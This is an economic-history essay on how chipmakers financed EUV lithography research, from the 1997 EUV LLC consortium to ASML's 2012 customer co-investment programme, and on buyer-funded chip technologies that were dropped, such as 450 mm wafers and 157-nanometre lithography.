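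The company agreed to pay all the costs, which it put at $250 million over three years. Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), a transcript of the launch, divides this into $130 million for the laboratories' expenses and $120 million in materials, equipment and the companies' own staff. Schacht and McLoughlin write that the laboratories would receive the full $250 million, which overstates the cash by $120 million. Sandia and Livermore each received 45% of the laboratory money, or about $58 million, and Berkeley received 10%.

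By the figures Moore gave that year, a new plant cost at least $1.2 billion, so the three-year programme cost about a fifth as much as one plant. Three companies could easily afford that for an option on the next generation of machines.

The payments went directly to research, unlike the margin on an ordinary purchase, but they added less than the full $130 million to national spending because they partly replaced a public budget. The laboratory directors did not expect their laboratories to grow and planned to staff the project mainly with people they already had. The companies also benefited from earlier public work for free. Federico Peña, the energy secretary, conceded that taxpayers would get no direct return on what the government had spent before 1997. Jerry Sanders, AMD's chief executive, answered that a successful American chip industry would pay large taxes.

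New American members could join for a minimum of $5 million. Micron and IBM later joined, as did the German chipmaker Infineon, which in 2000 offered $10 million for access over the Commerce Department's objections. Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* reports that the members extended the agreement past its March 2002 expiry and authorised up to $65 million more, bringing the total to as much as $315 million.

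In return, the members got exclusive rights to the laboratories' inventions within EUV lithography. Inventions with other uses went back to the laboratories, and the Energy Department could use the EUV work for defence without paying royalties. The machine builders had to deliver the first machines only to members. According to a draft paper by Borrus (1998) in *Foreign Participation in US-Funded R&D*, members would also receive discounts on machines that used the licensed technology and royalties on their sale. If EUV succeeded, chipmakers outside the consortium would therefore help pay back its members.

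The members' money for EUV research came ultimately from their customers. Intel wanted finer chips in order to sell more processors to computer makers, so its demand for EUV was derived from their demand for processors. After the crash in technology shares, world chip sales fell 32% in 2001 and most firms had less to spend on research. The few buyers funding EUV could keep paying through the slump because one of them, Intel, had a mass market. Its personal computer business stayed very profitable, and VerWey describes the company using those profits to keep EUV work going. In 2003 it bought $90 million of bonds from Nikon, partly to secure the Japanese toolmaker's commitment to EUV. It also put $20 million into Cymer, a light-source developer in San Diego.

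### The dispute over foreign toolmakers

EUV LLC owned rights to the technology but could not build machines, so it needed to license the technology to a toolmaker. American toolmakers were weak. According to Schacht and McLoughlin, Nikon had 50% of the world market for steppers, the machines that print chips, and Canon had 29%. ASML, then called ASM Lithography, had 10%, and all the American firms together had less than 10%. In January 1998, when Schacht and McLoughlin were writing, the consortium was negotiating licences with several suppliers, including Nikon.

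Critics in Washington objected that taxpayers had paid for the original research and that Nikon could use it to drive the remaining American toolmakers out of business. They pointed to Sematech, which had linked American chipmakers with American suppliers, as a better model. Supporters of the agreement replied that the consortium was paying for the work and so had a right to choose the best manufacturer it could find. They thought export controls and the rules on making products in the United States gave enough protection.

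The law left the argument unsettled. It told laboratories to prefer companies that would manufacture in the United States. It also told them to consider whether a foreign firm's government allowed American firms into similar agreements, but it did not exclude foreign companies. Schacht and McLoughlin doubted that a government could keep technology inside its borders for long, and they warned that dictating a chipmaker's suppliers might be fruitless or even harmful.

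American chipmakers wanted the best machines as early as possible, whoever built them, but American toolmakers wanted protection from the firms most likely to build them. The Commerce Department held a forum on a possible consortium of American companies to develop the machines, and reported an industry estimate that the world market for EUV technology could reach $18 billion to $25 billion by 2012.

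In the end, the government kept the Japanese firms out and let ASML in. ASML came from a country that both the American and Japanese industries saw as neutral, and it was a much smaller threat than Nikon. Gwyn later regretted the exclusion of the Japanese firms, writing that the consortium's failure to foresee it had prevented strong competition among EUV suppliers.

### How ASML took the technology on

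ASML had started its own EUV programme in 1997. The next year it formed a European research group, EUCLIDES, with the German optics maker Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, which supplied light sources. The European Commission helped fund the group directly, and European taxpayers also contributed through the public institutes that took part, including Germany's national measurement institute. VerWey describes the European effort as small compared with the American and Japanese ones, but Zeiss and a German research institute were making progress on mirror coatings by 2000.

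Intel pushed EUV LLC to admit ASML, expecting this to speed progress. To get in, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55% of the parts for its future EUV machines from American suppliers and to share the findings of EUCLIDES. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) dates the contract to June 1999. At that point, ASML was also researching electron-beam and ion-beam printing as a hedge. It dropped the electron-beam venture in early 2001, saying that EUV was likely to serve more generations of chips.

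The two American firms best placed to build an EUV machine, Silicon Valley Group (SVG) and Ultratech Stepper, had supported the programme but sent nobody to its launch. Moore explained that companies find it hard to raise research spending in the middle of a budget year. SVG probably had a more basic problem, which was too little revenue to fund years of development without a product. It led the market for the most advanced machines of the day, but Borrus puts its share of all lithography sales in 1996 below 5%. EUV LLC's money did not solve this, because it paid for laboratory research and components rather than for a toolmaker's engineers and factories. The chipmakers also did not want to depend on a single supplier, even an American one, and according to VerWey, Intel doubted that SVG could deliver at all.

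Intel therefore lobbied for ASML to buy SVG. ASML made its offer in 2000 and completed the purchase the next year after a long national security review. The purchase left no American lithography toolmaker and gave ASML a good chance of winning Intel's business, since SVG had been Intel's usual supplier.

ASML's own spending on EUV is hard to measure. Hofman writes of billions in research over four decades without dividing the sum among ASML, its suppliers and governments. The company began in 2001 by assigning "a small group of people and modest resources" to a prototype. It shipped two prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and in 2009 opened a complex at its headquarters with 10,000 square metres of cleanrooms and workspace for EUV. While EUV earned nothing, ASML still sold ordinary machines, and the premium that customers paid for them very likely financed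 much of the work.

### A test machine but no product

EUV LLC's main result was the Engineering Test Stand, which Sandia designed and assembled. The partners announced its completion in April 2001. It projected circuit patterns with EUV light from a laser-heated plasma, as ASML's production machines do today. Members could use it to test masks and photoresist before commercial EUV machines were available.

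The research also changed opinion in the industry. Rick Stulen, who helped lead the laboratories' work, recalled that EUV came last when attendees at an early Sematech meeting voted on replacements for existing lithography. Two years later the industry rated it the most likely replacement. VerWey partly credits ASML, whose entry in 1999 drew interest away from the competing methods.

EUV LLC had aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004, but when it closed that year, nobody could make chips commercially with EUV. Engineers still lacked a bright and durable light source, masks without defects, mirrors that would last and photoresist that was both sharp and sensitive. A keynote speaker at a 2005 conference predicted that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

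The members' original timetable was far too optimistic. Moore said in 1997 that the industry would need EUV in production by about 2002. Halfhill (2003) reported in *Microprocessor Report* that in early 2003 Intel was planning pilot production for 2007–2008. The delay did chipmakers little harm because engineers kept finding ways to print smaller features with the older ultraviolet light. This also made EUV less urgent for the customers paying for it.

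Money was part of the problem too. VerWey suggests that research on this scale works best with $200 million to $300 million a year for five to ten years, or $1 billion to $3 billion in total. EUV LLC committed up to $315 million, a tenth to a third of that. DARPA, Intel, ASML and the Japanese and European programmes also spent money, but on overlapping work and partly on other methods. Buyers had financed the search for a working principle quite cheaply. The engineering that followed cost far more, and toolmakers paid for most of it.

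In 2001, Nikon and ASML were quoting $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine. ASML shipped its first pre-production machine in 2010 at a price of $120 million. The buyer was Samsung, which had never belonged to EUV LLC, so the members' 1997 right to the first machines did not put them ahead in 2010. The members also did not get the choice of suppliers they had wanted. Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, as costs kept rising, which left ASML as the only supplier.

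The hardest technical problem, the light source, remained unsolved. NIST's *Next Generation Lithography*, a February 2011 white paper by staff of Cymer, Berkeley and Sematech, still listed the source, photoresist and masks as areas for study. The paper was written to make a case for public research and may have stressed unsolved problems for that reason, but ASML's customers were also complaining about the source. By then ASML was short of cash, and in 2012 it asked its largest customers to help pay for the rest of the work.

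## Intel, TSMC and Samsung invest in ASML, 2012–2019

In July 2012 ASML offered its largest customers up to a quarter of its shares if they would also help pay for its research. Within seven weeks Intel, TSMC and Samsung had agreed. ASML kept none of the money from the shares, and Intel, which promised most of the research money, wanted two-thirds of its contribution to go to larger silicon wafers. These terms don't fully match the usual account that the three chipmakers bought 23% of ASML to pay for EUV. Hofman, writing for ASML, gives much the same account.

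### Two separate payments

Under ASML's Customer Co-Investment Program, each company bought new shares and separately promised a fixed sum for research, payable between 2013 and 2017. All three paid €39.91 a share, ASML's average market price over the twenty trading days up to 6 July 2012. In the table, Intel's payment for shares is the number it bought multiplied by that price.

| Investor | Stake in ASML | Payment for shares (€ million) | Promised for research (€ million) |
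|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | 2,513 | 829 |
| TSMC | 5% | 838 | 276 |
| Samsung | 3% | 503 | 276 |
| Total | 23% | 3,854 | 1,381 |

Intel signed first, on terms that ASML published on 9 July (ASML, 2012). TSMC followed in August. In that announcement, Shang-yi Chiang, a senior TSMC executive, named the rising cost of making wafers as one of the industry's biggest problems (ASML, 2012). He wanted faster progress on EUV, better versions of the existing machines, and equipment for larger wafers. Samsung came last and promised as much for research as TSMC, for a smaller stake. Its promise brought the research commitments up to the target, and ASML stopped looking for investors with 2% of its shares still on offer (ASML, 2012).

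### Intel's money for larger wafers

The most advanced fabs used wafers 300 mm across. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, and Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief operating officer, said the change would effectively double a factory's capacity for a fraction of the cost of building more. Intel set aside €553 million of its research money for 450 mm machines and €277 million for EUV.

The wafer project also came first in the commitments. Intel tied its €553 million for that project to an initial purchase of 9.99% of the shares, which ASML already had authority to issue. The EUV money came with the remaining 5%, which needed a vote of ASML's shareholders. If they had voted no, Intel would still have had to fund the wafer project but would have owed nothing for EUV. The limit on ASML's authority explains the two steps, but the companies chose to tie the wafer project to the step that didn't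 need a vote.

Even the EUV money was formally for a later generation of machines than the one ASML was struggling to finish. That restriction probably mattered less than it sounds, since customers' money for later machines left ASML with more of its own to spend on the current one. At signing, the three customers had committed between €277 million and €829 million to EUV, or 20% to 60% of the research total. The higher figure applies if TSMC and Samsung meant all of their money for EUV.

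In November 2013 ASML paused its 450 mm work until demand was clear. According to its report on 2014 (ASML 2015), the contracts let ASML abandon either project if it proved infeasible or too few chipmakers wanted the machines, and the parties could then agree on another. If they failed to agree, ASML could still bill Intel for the rest of the funding in any year when ASML's own research spending stayed above a set minimum. Intel therefore carried much of the risk that it had picked the wrong project. The two companies agreed to move the 450 mm money to "other lithography projects", including work useful for both wafer sizes. Some of it may have gone to EUV, but that description is too broad to show how much.

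### Where the share money went

ASML passed the €3.85 billion on to its existing shareholders. In September 2012 shareholders approved what ASML (2012) called a synthetic buyback, which combined a cash payment with a reduction in the number of shares. For every 100 shares, an existing shareholder received €918 and kept 77 shares, which was equivalent to selling 23 shares at €39.91 each. Intel, TSMC and Samsung did not take part, so the total number of shares stayed about the same, and the three customers owned 23% of them.

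ASML had money, but it wanted help with a research bill that it found too large to pay alone. It was already running regular share buybacks when it announced the investment programme, and it suspended them only for regulatory reasons. In 2013 and 2014 it spent €1.0 billion on regular buybacks and €484 million on dividends, more in total than the customers had promised for research over five years.

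ASML said the purpose was to share risk with some of its largest customers, which fits these figures better. Worldwide sales of lithography machines were volatile, rising from $2.5 billion in 2009 to $8.2 billion in 2011 and then falling to $6.1 billion in 2012. An ordinary customer can cancel or delay an order in a slump, but the three investors owed their research money anyway. The payments to shareholders don't show that ASML would have spent as much on EUV by itself, since its shareholders may have tolerated the research bill partly because customers were sharing it.

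### Few rights for the investors

The shares gave the customers very little power. Dutch foundations held them and issued receipts to the three companies, which could vote only on exceptional matters such as a merger, the company's dissolution or a very large issue of new shares. For six years none of the three could take its stake above 19.9% without ASML's approval. They could not sell for the first two and a half years, except in a few cases such as a takeover bid. After that, Intel could sell no more than 4% of ASML's shares on the stock exchange in any six months, and the other two had lower limits, although larger private sales were exempt.

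ASML also kept sole control of the research and owned every invention that came out of it. Eric Meurice, its chief executive, promised that the results would be available to every chipmaker without restriction. In 2014 ASML sold to the ten chipmakers with the largest capital spending, so at least seven of them could buy the improved machines without having paid towards the research.

In 1997 the members of EUV LLC had bargained for much more than Intel, TSMC and Samsung did in 2012, including exclusive rights and a share of royalties. By 2012 ASML was the only company still building EUV machines, and it had good reason not to favour three customers over its others. Shares were an indirect substitute for royalties. When the research raised ASML's value by one euro, the three investors together gained 23 cents, even if the increase came from sales to their competitors.

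Intel also committed to advance purchase orders for 450 mm and EUV development and production machines, which made it an anchor customer as well as a funder. ASML did not announce the value of these orders. A separate commercial agreement gave Intel discounts and credits, which matter a good deal in working out how much it actually contributed.

### How much of the research the customers paid for

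ASML reported the customers' contributions under "other income", and the amounts look small beside its research spending. The table's figures for 2013 and 2014 come from ASML's 2014 report, and those for 2016 and 2017 come from its *Summary US GAAP Consolidated Statements of Operations*. The two sets follow different accounting standards, but the research totals are close enough to compare. The 2015 figures are ASML's first-quarter forecasts multiplied by four.

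| Year | Research spending (€ million) | Customer contributions in other income (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 887.7 | 64.4 | 7.3% |
| 2014 | 1,081.1 | 81.0 | 7.5% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 1,040 | 80 | 7.7% |
| 2016 | 1,105.8 | 93.8 | 8.5% |
| 2017 | 1,259.7 | 95.8 | 7.6% |
| Total | 5,374 | 415 | 7.7% |

The research estimate for 2015 is consistent with ASML's five-year total. ASML put its research spending at €7.0 billion from 2015 to 2019, including €1.6 billion in 2018 and €2.0 billion in 2019. That leaves €3.4 billion for 2015 to 2017, the same as in the table.

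Only €415 million of the promised €1,381 million appears in the third column, mostly because none of Intel's €829 million went into other income. Intel was a large shareholder and was also receiving discounts, so ASML set aside all of Intel's research money and recognised it as income only when Intel earned the discounts and credits.

ASML counted another €123.4 million of the customers' research money as payment for their shares. Its share price had risen between the agreement and the issue of the shares, so they were worth €3,977 million when issued, €123.4 million more than the customers had paid for them.

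These three amounts add up to about €1,367 million, within €14 million of the total promised. The match is good but not conclusive, because it depends on the estimate for 2015 and assumes that TSMC and Samsung, not Intel, paid off the whole €123.4 million. If Intel's money covered some of that, the gap is larger.

It is also unclear when ASML recognised Intel's money as income. Because the money was tied to discounts on machines, ASML probably recorded it in sales, where it would have offset the lower prices Intel paid. The summary statements for 2016 and 2017 have no separate line for it, so the amount recognised by the end of 2017 is unknown.

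The customers therefore paid for more than 8% of the research, but how much more depends on Intel's discounts. If the discounts were worth little, the customers paid for about 26% of ASML's research over the five years (€1,381 million of €5,374 million). If Intel eventually got all €829 million back in cheaper machines, its research money was in effect an early payment for equipment. In that case only TSMC and Samsung made a net contribution, and their €552 million was about 10% of the total. Intel's money would still have helped, since ASML could use it in the meantime.

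### Older machines, Cymer and Zeiss

Customers also paid for most of the remaining research, but through ordinary purchases. Gross profit is what a company has left from its sales after subtracting the cost of making the goods, the N × (p − c) of the earlier formula. ASML's gross profit was €2.5 billion in 2014, more than twice its research spending. Five of the 136 machines ASML recorded as sold that year were EUV systems, but ASML said that EUV sales were not yet contributing to gross profit. The profit came from machines using older kinds of ultraviolet light, and from servicing and upgrading machines already installed.

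This demand was also concentrated. In 2013 one customer, which ASML did not name, bought €2.06 billion of its products, or 39% of ASML's sales. At ASML's average margin that year, those purchases brought in about €820 million of gross profit, nearly as much as Intel promised for research over five years. In 2014 the largest customer accounted for 26% of sales. Much of this demand depended on sales of phones and computers.

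Some of ASML's largest payments for EUV fell outside its research budget. The most urgent was for the light source. ASML had worked with possible suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States before choosing the design from Cymer, in which Intel had earlier invested. In May 2013 ASML bought Cymer, paying €443.7 million of the price in cash. This let ASML direct the work on the light source, which was holding up everything else. It also gained an established business, and a full year of Cymer's results was one of the main reasons ASML's service revenue and gross profit rose in 2014.

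ASML spent €569 million on property and equipment in 2013 and 2014, mostly on expanding its EUV production facilities, before it could sell EUV machines in quantity.

The third large payment went to Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that was ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other optical parts. Purchases from Zeiss made up 26% of ASML's cost of sales in 2014. According to ASML's *Integrated Report 2017*, it finished buying a 24.9% stake in the company that owns Carl Zeiss SMT on 29 June 2017. Its cash-flow statement for that quarter shows a payment of €1.0 billion for investments of this kind. ASML was now the large customer buying a minority stake in a supplier it could not replace, as its own customers had done five years earlier. One reason for the purchase was probably that the next generation of EUV machines needed Zeiss to make and measure mirrors in an entirely new way.

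ASML spent about €2.0 billion, more than the customers promised, on the cash part of the Cymer purchase, property and equipment in 2013 and 2014, and the Zeiss stake. The research spending in the table does not include any of this, although it is uncertain how much of the Zeiss payment went to new work.

Hofman's history gives no exact total for EUV research. The €5.4 billion in the table covers all of ASML's research from 2013 to 2017, so it is an upper limit. In 2014 EUV was one of three main programmes, alongside the older ultraviolet machines and the measuring tools and software that help chipmakers print accurately. Spending rose that year mainly because of EUV and the next version of the older machines. A reasonable guess is that EUV accounted for between a third and a half of the five-year total, or €1.8 billion to €2.7 billion. On that guess, the customers' €1.38 billion would have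 covered at least half of the EUV research in those years if all of it had gone to EUV. But a large part of it was for other things, and Intel recovered some of its share in discounts.

### Thirteen years late

Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once expected mass production of chips with EUV to begin in 2006, but it began in 2019. At a workshop that year, he held up a Samsung phone with an EUV-printed chip and admitted to being 13 years late.

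Most of the technical delay after 2010 came from the light source. The first machine ASML delivered that year produced one watt of EUV light, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, while a factory needed 250 watts. Cymer's design creates a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun by hitting 50,000 tin droplets a second. Danny Brown, who works on the source at ASML, told Hofman that early results had wrongly made the problem look easier than expected.

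By the end of 2014 the source had reached 100 watts, and machines at several customers had printed 500 wafers a day, the target for that year. The full target was 125 wafers an hour, or 3,000 a day. If a machine costs $3,000 an hour to own, as in the earlier example, each exposure costs $144 at 500 wafers a day and $24 at 3,000. ASML's target for 2015 was 1,000 wafers a day, at which each exposure would still have cost $72.

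Even so, TSMC ordered two EUV machines for use in production, with delivery in 2015. Chipmakers started ordering in larger numbers about two years later. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML steps up R&D expenditure* (2017) reported in October that ASML had sold six EUV machines that year and had orders for 23 more at about €100 million each. Those orders were worth €2.3 billion, considerably more than the customers' research commitments. Benschop dated the programme's success to 2018, when customers were spending billions on fabs and EUV machines.

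The light source was one cause of the delay. Another was that chipmakers generally needed one or two generations of chips to learn how to use EUV, and had to adapt the masks, the photoresist and the software for designing chips. They paid for this learning out of their own research budgets, in addition to any money they gave ASML. ASML's accounts don't include this spending, so EUV certainly cost the chipmakers more than the co-investment figures suggest.

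In ASML's *Integrated Report 2019* (2019), chief executive Peter Wennink called 2019 the year in which customers started high-volume manufacturing with EUV. He thanked the three customer-investors, whose research contributions had ended two years earlier, and said that ASML would "now start to earn back our EUV investments". The first product with EUV-printed chips was Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phone. Samsung had helped fund the research, and because it made both chips and phones, it didn't have to wait for another company to see the value of a better chip.

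### What the investors gained on their shares

The three companies' stakes rose in value well before EUV was profitable. In January 2015 ASML planned to buy back up to €750 million of its shares, and up to 3.3 million more for its employees. It valued the two purchases at about €1 billion in total at the share price then. That puts the 3.3 million shares at roughly €250 million, or about €76 each, though the €1 billion is rounded and the price could have been anywhere from roughly €60 to €90.

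At €60 a share, the three stakes were worth €1.9 billion more than the companies had paid for them. At €90, the gain was €4.8 billion. Both gains exceeded the €1.38 billion the companies had promised for research, which they still had three years to finish paying. Each €10 rise in the share price added about €630 million to the value of Intel's stake, €210 million to TSMC's and €126 million to Samsung's.

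Intel and TSMC each needed an ASML share price of about €53 to recover both their share purchases and their research money. Samsung needed about €62 because it had promised the same research money as TSMC but bought fewer shares. These figures exclude dividends, interest and Intel's discounts.

Those gains were on paper, since the investors could not sell until the first half of 2015. Each company's actual gain depended on when it sold, and calculating a total would require the companies' own records of those sales. The gains were not strictly a reward for funding research. The customers had paid close to the market price, so anyone who bought ASML shares in July 2012 would have made the same percentage gain without promising to fund research. The programme let the customers buy a very large block at that price from existing shareholders, who gave up the later rise on 23 of every 100 shares.

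By January 2015, Intel and TSMC had more than covered their research commitments through the rise in the value of their ASML shares, and Samsung probably had too. ASML was still making no gross profit on its EUV machines then.

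## Chip technologies that large buyers funded and dropped

EUV-printed chips reached phones 22 years after chipmakers started paying for the research, but other technologies with wealthy backers never reached a factory. In the best-documented failure, Intel and four other chipmakers joined New York State in trying to replace the standard 300 mm silicon wafer with a 450 mm one. Three rivals of EUV, which printed chips with X-rays, electron beams or 157-nanometre light, also had wealthy backers. These four documented cases are not a complete count, because companies leave little record of projects they drop early in their own laboratories. The cases can't give a precise success rate and are more useful for working out why such projects fail.

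### The case for a larger wafer

In many steps of chipmaking, a machine treats the whole wafer at once. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, but coating or etching it takes less than 2.25 times as much time and material, so each chip should cost less. Krzanich of Intel said in New Electronics' *Intel to invest $4.1bn in ASML* that earlier moves to larger wafers had cut the cost of a chip by 30% to 40%, and that he expected similar benefits again.

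Scotten Jones, who builds cost models of fabs, calculated a smaller saving of 20% to 25% (cited in McLellan, 2022, *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?*). At that saving, a 450 mm wafer would cost 69% to 80% more to process than a 300 mm one and provide 125% more silicon. Lithography limited the saving because a lithography machine exposes a wafer one small area at a time, so 2.25 times the area takes roughly 2.25 times as long. Chipmakers were also starting to expose some layers several times, which raised lithography's share of each chip's cost, and lithography was the step where a larger wafer helped least.

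Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to work towards making chips on 450 mm wafers. Bob Bruck, an Intel vice-president, predicted in *Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition* that the change would follow the pattern of earlier changes in wafer size.

Shang-yi Chiang, TSMC's former research head, described a competitive motive for 450 mm wafers in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). He said toolmakers would build their newest machines only for the larger wafer, and smaller chipmakers that couldn't fill a 450 mm plant would drop out of the competition. He thought this mattered more than productivity.

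### Who paid for the consortium

Around 2011, Intel, TSMC, Samsung, IBM and GlobalFoundries formed the Global 450 Consortium, or G450C, with New York State and its nanotechnology college in Albany. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* puts the consortium's commitment at about $825 million over five years, a little more than half of it from equipment suppliers. The state also pledged $200 million, and the college had a new $365 million cleanroom for the work.

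The five chipmakers therefore contributed about $400 million at most, or $80 million each if they split it equally. Intel had promised ASML more than nine times that share for 450 mm lithography alone. eTeknix's *450mm Wafers Likely Won't Happen Anytime Soon* gives a total of $4.8 billion, which may include other investment at the Albany site. The smaller figure is more believable because it comes with a breakdown.

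Toolmakers had long opposed the plan. By 2010 large ones outside Europe had publicly attacked it, according to slides by Castellano (2010). Their experience with earlier changes in wafer size explains some of this opposition. By Jones's account, Intel paid for much of the move to 150 mm wafers, and IBM paid for much of the move to 200 mm. At 300 mm the chipmakers pushed much of the cost onto the toolmakers, who took a long time to recover it.

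The economics of 450 mm wafers looked no better. If chipmakers needed 100 etching machines to meet demand with 300 mm wafers, and the larger wafers doubled each machine's output, they would then need only 50. The toolmaker, having paid to develop the new machine, would have to charge twice as much for it just to keep its revenue level, and the chipmakers would save nothing on etching equipment. Unless cheaper chips brought in many more buyers, much of the chipmakers' gain would have come at the toolmakers' expense.

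McLellan cites a 1997 Sematech study which found that a wafer size stays in production for about 24 years, long enough for everyone to recover the investment. Since 450 mm wafers could not have entered production before the 7-nanometre generation, recovering the investment in them would have taken until 2040 or later.

The toolmakers also had to move together, because no 450 mm factory could open until every kind of machine, including furnaces and inspection tools, existed in the larger size. A toolmaker that finished early would have had no factory to sell to.

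### TSMC changes its mind

According to ASML, Krzanich hoped in July 2012 for prototype 450 mm lithography machines as early as 2015. The next month, when TSMC joined ASML's investment programme, Chiang publicly asked for larger-wafer equipment too. Chiang has said that about seven months later he told Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, to stop promoting the larger wafers.

TSMC's earlier rivals were smaller than TSMC, so larger wafers hurt them more. By 2013 its main rivals were Intel and Samsung, both bigger than TSMC. Chiang put TSMC's research staff at 6,000 engineers and guessed that Intel had 8,000. If 450 mm work took 3,000 engineers from each, TSMC would have 3,000 left for everything else and Intel would have 5,000. TSMC's remaining staff would be 60% of Intel's, instead of the original 75%.

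Chang heard similar objections from the head of Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, and sent Chiang to see other toolmakers. KLA and Lam Research opposed the change, and Tokyo Electron refused to meet him. After at least ten internal meetings, Chang decided not to support 450 mm. He worried that announcing this would make TSMC look short-sighted, so the company would say instead that advanced technology was its priority.

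In July 2013, ASML arranged a private meeting of Intel, Samsung and TSMC at a San Francisco trade show. Bill Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing technology, urged the others to share the cost and move quickly. Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Holt walked out when Chiang gave TSMC's answer.

This is one participant's account, given nine years later, and he worked for Intel's competitor. His claim that Intel had already spent "a couple billion dollars" on preparations is especially uncertain. ASML's annual report for 2013 supports his main point, stating that the company paused its 450 mm work that November "following our customers' decision". But the project did not end as suddenly as Chiang remembered. In January 2014 the consortium's general manager still expected volume production in 2018 or 2019 and counted 41 machines finished or in use, according to *The State of 450mm Wafers.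 And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014).

### How the programme ended

ASML and Intel's *450mm NRE Funding Agreement* (2012) let Intel leave early only if it paid everything it still owed at once. The two companies later moved the €553 million to other lithography work, and ASML reassigned its engineers. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*, an ASML spokesperson described the project as paused rather than killed, and said that much of the work would also serve future machines for ordinary wafers.

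ASML's 2013 report shows that TSMC's and Samsung's research money went entirely to EUV, so they had none to move there from other projects, and EUV had 60% of the customers' total from the start. TSMC had publicly asked for larger-wafer equipment, but only Intel was paying ASML to develop it.

Jones recalled that in 2014 Intel had underused factories and an empty new building, Fab 42, and pulled its resources off 450 mm. A company that can't fill its factories gains little from doubling their capacity. SemiWiki reports that TSMC wound down its part in the consortium two years later. According to *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017), the consortium stopped work at the end of 2016, when its members judged that the time was wrong for an optional second phase. By 2022 the only 450 mm fab had closed, and McLellan knew of no research still under way.

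### X-rays, electron beams and 157-nanometre light

When Intel was setting up EUV LLC in 1997, the industry had no obvious successor to its existing machines. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel is prime mover to fund EUV litho project* (1997) listed four candidates (193-nanometre light, X-rays, electron beams and EUV) and found major weaknesses in all of them. Optical engineers did not agree that EUV could work. One Intel manager doubted that 193-nanometre machines would be ready for the company's next process, but 193-nanometre light later printed features as small as 38 nanometres.

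IBM, DARPA and Sematech all supported X-ray lithography, and IBM installed a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that gives off X-rays, at its plant in East Fishkill, New York. In proximity printing, engineers held the mask a few hundredths of a millimetre from the wafer and shone X-rays through it to cast a shadow of the circuit. Because X-rays are very hard to focus, the shadow was the same size as the mask, so the mask had to be as fine as the chip itself. Ordinary machines shrink the pattern, usually by a factor of four, which lets mask makers work at four times the scale.

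The main sponsors of X-ray lithography had given up on it by around 2000. Masks remained difficult, and lithography with ordinary light kept improving. IBM's total spending on X-ray lithography is uncertain, as is the share of DARPA's lithography money that went to it.

Bell Laboratories, which became part of Lucent in 1996, developed the electron-beam lithography method SCALPEL. It sent electrons through a thin mask on which patches of heavy metal scattered some of them. A plate with a small opening then blocked most of the scattered electrons, and those that passed through formed the image. Photonics Online reported in 1999 that ASML was working on SCALPEL with Lucent and Applied Materials. How much the partners spent is uncertain. SCALPEL was less clearly buyer-funded, since ASML and Applied Materials sold chipmaking machines, although Lucent made chips.

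The method used electrons, which repel each other, so a stronger beam printed faster but blurred the pattern. ASML dropped the venture in early 2001, arguing that EUV would probably last for more generations. By then, some sponsors had pursued more than one technology. The chipmaker Infineon, for instance, took part in an ion-beam programme with ASML and also sought to join EUV LLC.

The industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on 157-nanometre lithography. Ordinary lens glass absorbs light of that wavelength, so toolmakers needed lenses made from large, nearly perfect crystals of calcium fluoride. Meanwhile, engineers printed finer features with 193-nanometre light by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. Chip History describes an early ASML immersion machine adapted from an existing model.

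Water helps because it lets the lens deliver light at steeper angles, which raises the numerical aperture. The narrowest repeating lines a machine can print in a single exposure have a width of about a quarter of the wavelength divided by that aperture. The apertures below come from ASML's 2013 report, except for the 157-nanometre one, which assumes the same aperture as the best dry 193-nanometre machine.

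| Method | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Theoretical limit (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, dry | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
| 157 nm, dry | 157 | 0.93 | 42 |
| 193 nm, immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |

Immersion therefore printed finer lines than 157-nanometre light would have, using familiar lenses and lasers. Water absorbs 157-nanometre light, so chipmakers could not easily combine the two methods. Intel dropped 157-nanometre lithography from its plans in 2003, and Nikon abandoned it in 2005. More money from buyers would probably not have saved it.

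### Why EUV survived

A better or cheaper alternative ended 157-nanometre lithography and explains much of what happened to X-rays. TSMC chose to keep shrinking features on 300 mm wafers instead of moving to 450 mm ones. EUV had a cheaper alternative too, because for years chipmakers could expose a layer several times with immersion machines. But each new generation needed more exposures, which made that route more expensive. The table shows that EUV also offered a much larger improvement. Light at 157 nanometres improved on dry 193-nanometre light by only 19%, which engineers could match by improving the old machines. EUV's theoretical limit was 3.5 times finer than that of immersion, a gain too large to match that way.

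Disagreement over timing badly damaged the 450 mm project. EUV's buyers also disagreed, but they could move at different speeds because EUV machines print the same 300 mm wafers as older ones. Samsung and TSMC were using EUV in production in 2019, years before Intel. In 2013 chipmakers were planning their next generation around multiple exposures, with EUV as an option they could add one layer at a time. Two years later a single customer ordered 15 EUV machines, worth roughly $1.1 billion at the price Electronics360 reported. A chipmaker that wanted 450 mm wafers could not act alone, because it needed a complete set of new machines and the toolmakers needed several customers to cover the cost of developing them.

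Toolmakers complained that they would bear the cost while chipmakers got the benefit. This complaint also applies best to 450 mm wafers, but it can't fully explain why they were dropped, because the change to 300 mm succeeded on similar terms. It doesn't fit X-ray lithography, since IBM was a prospective user and paid for much of the work itself.

Intel's contract with ASML was a partial remedy. It covered a large part of one supplier's cost, but ASML's machines gained the least from a larger wafer. Most of the saving would have come from machines made by companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. If five suppliers had each needed as much as Intel promised ASML, the total would have been about €2.8 billion. Intel could have afforded that over five years, but it had little reason to pay alone for machines that TSMC and Samsung could also buy.

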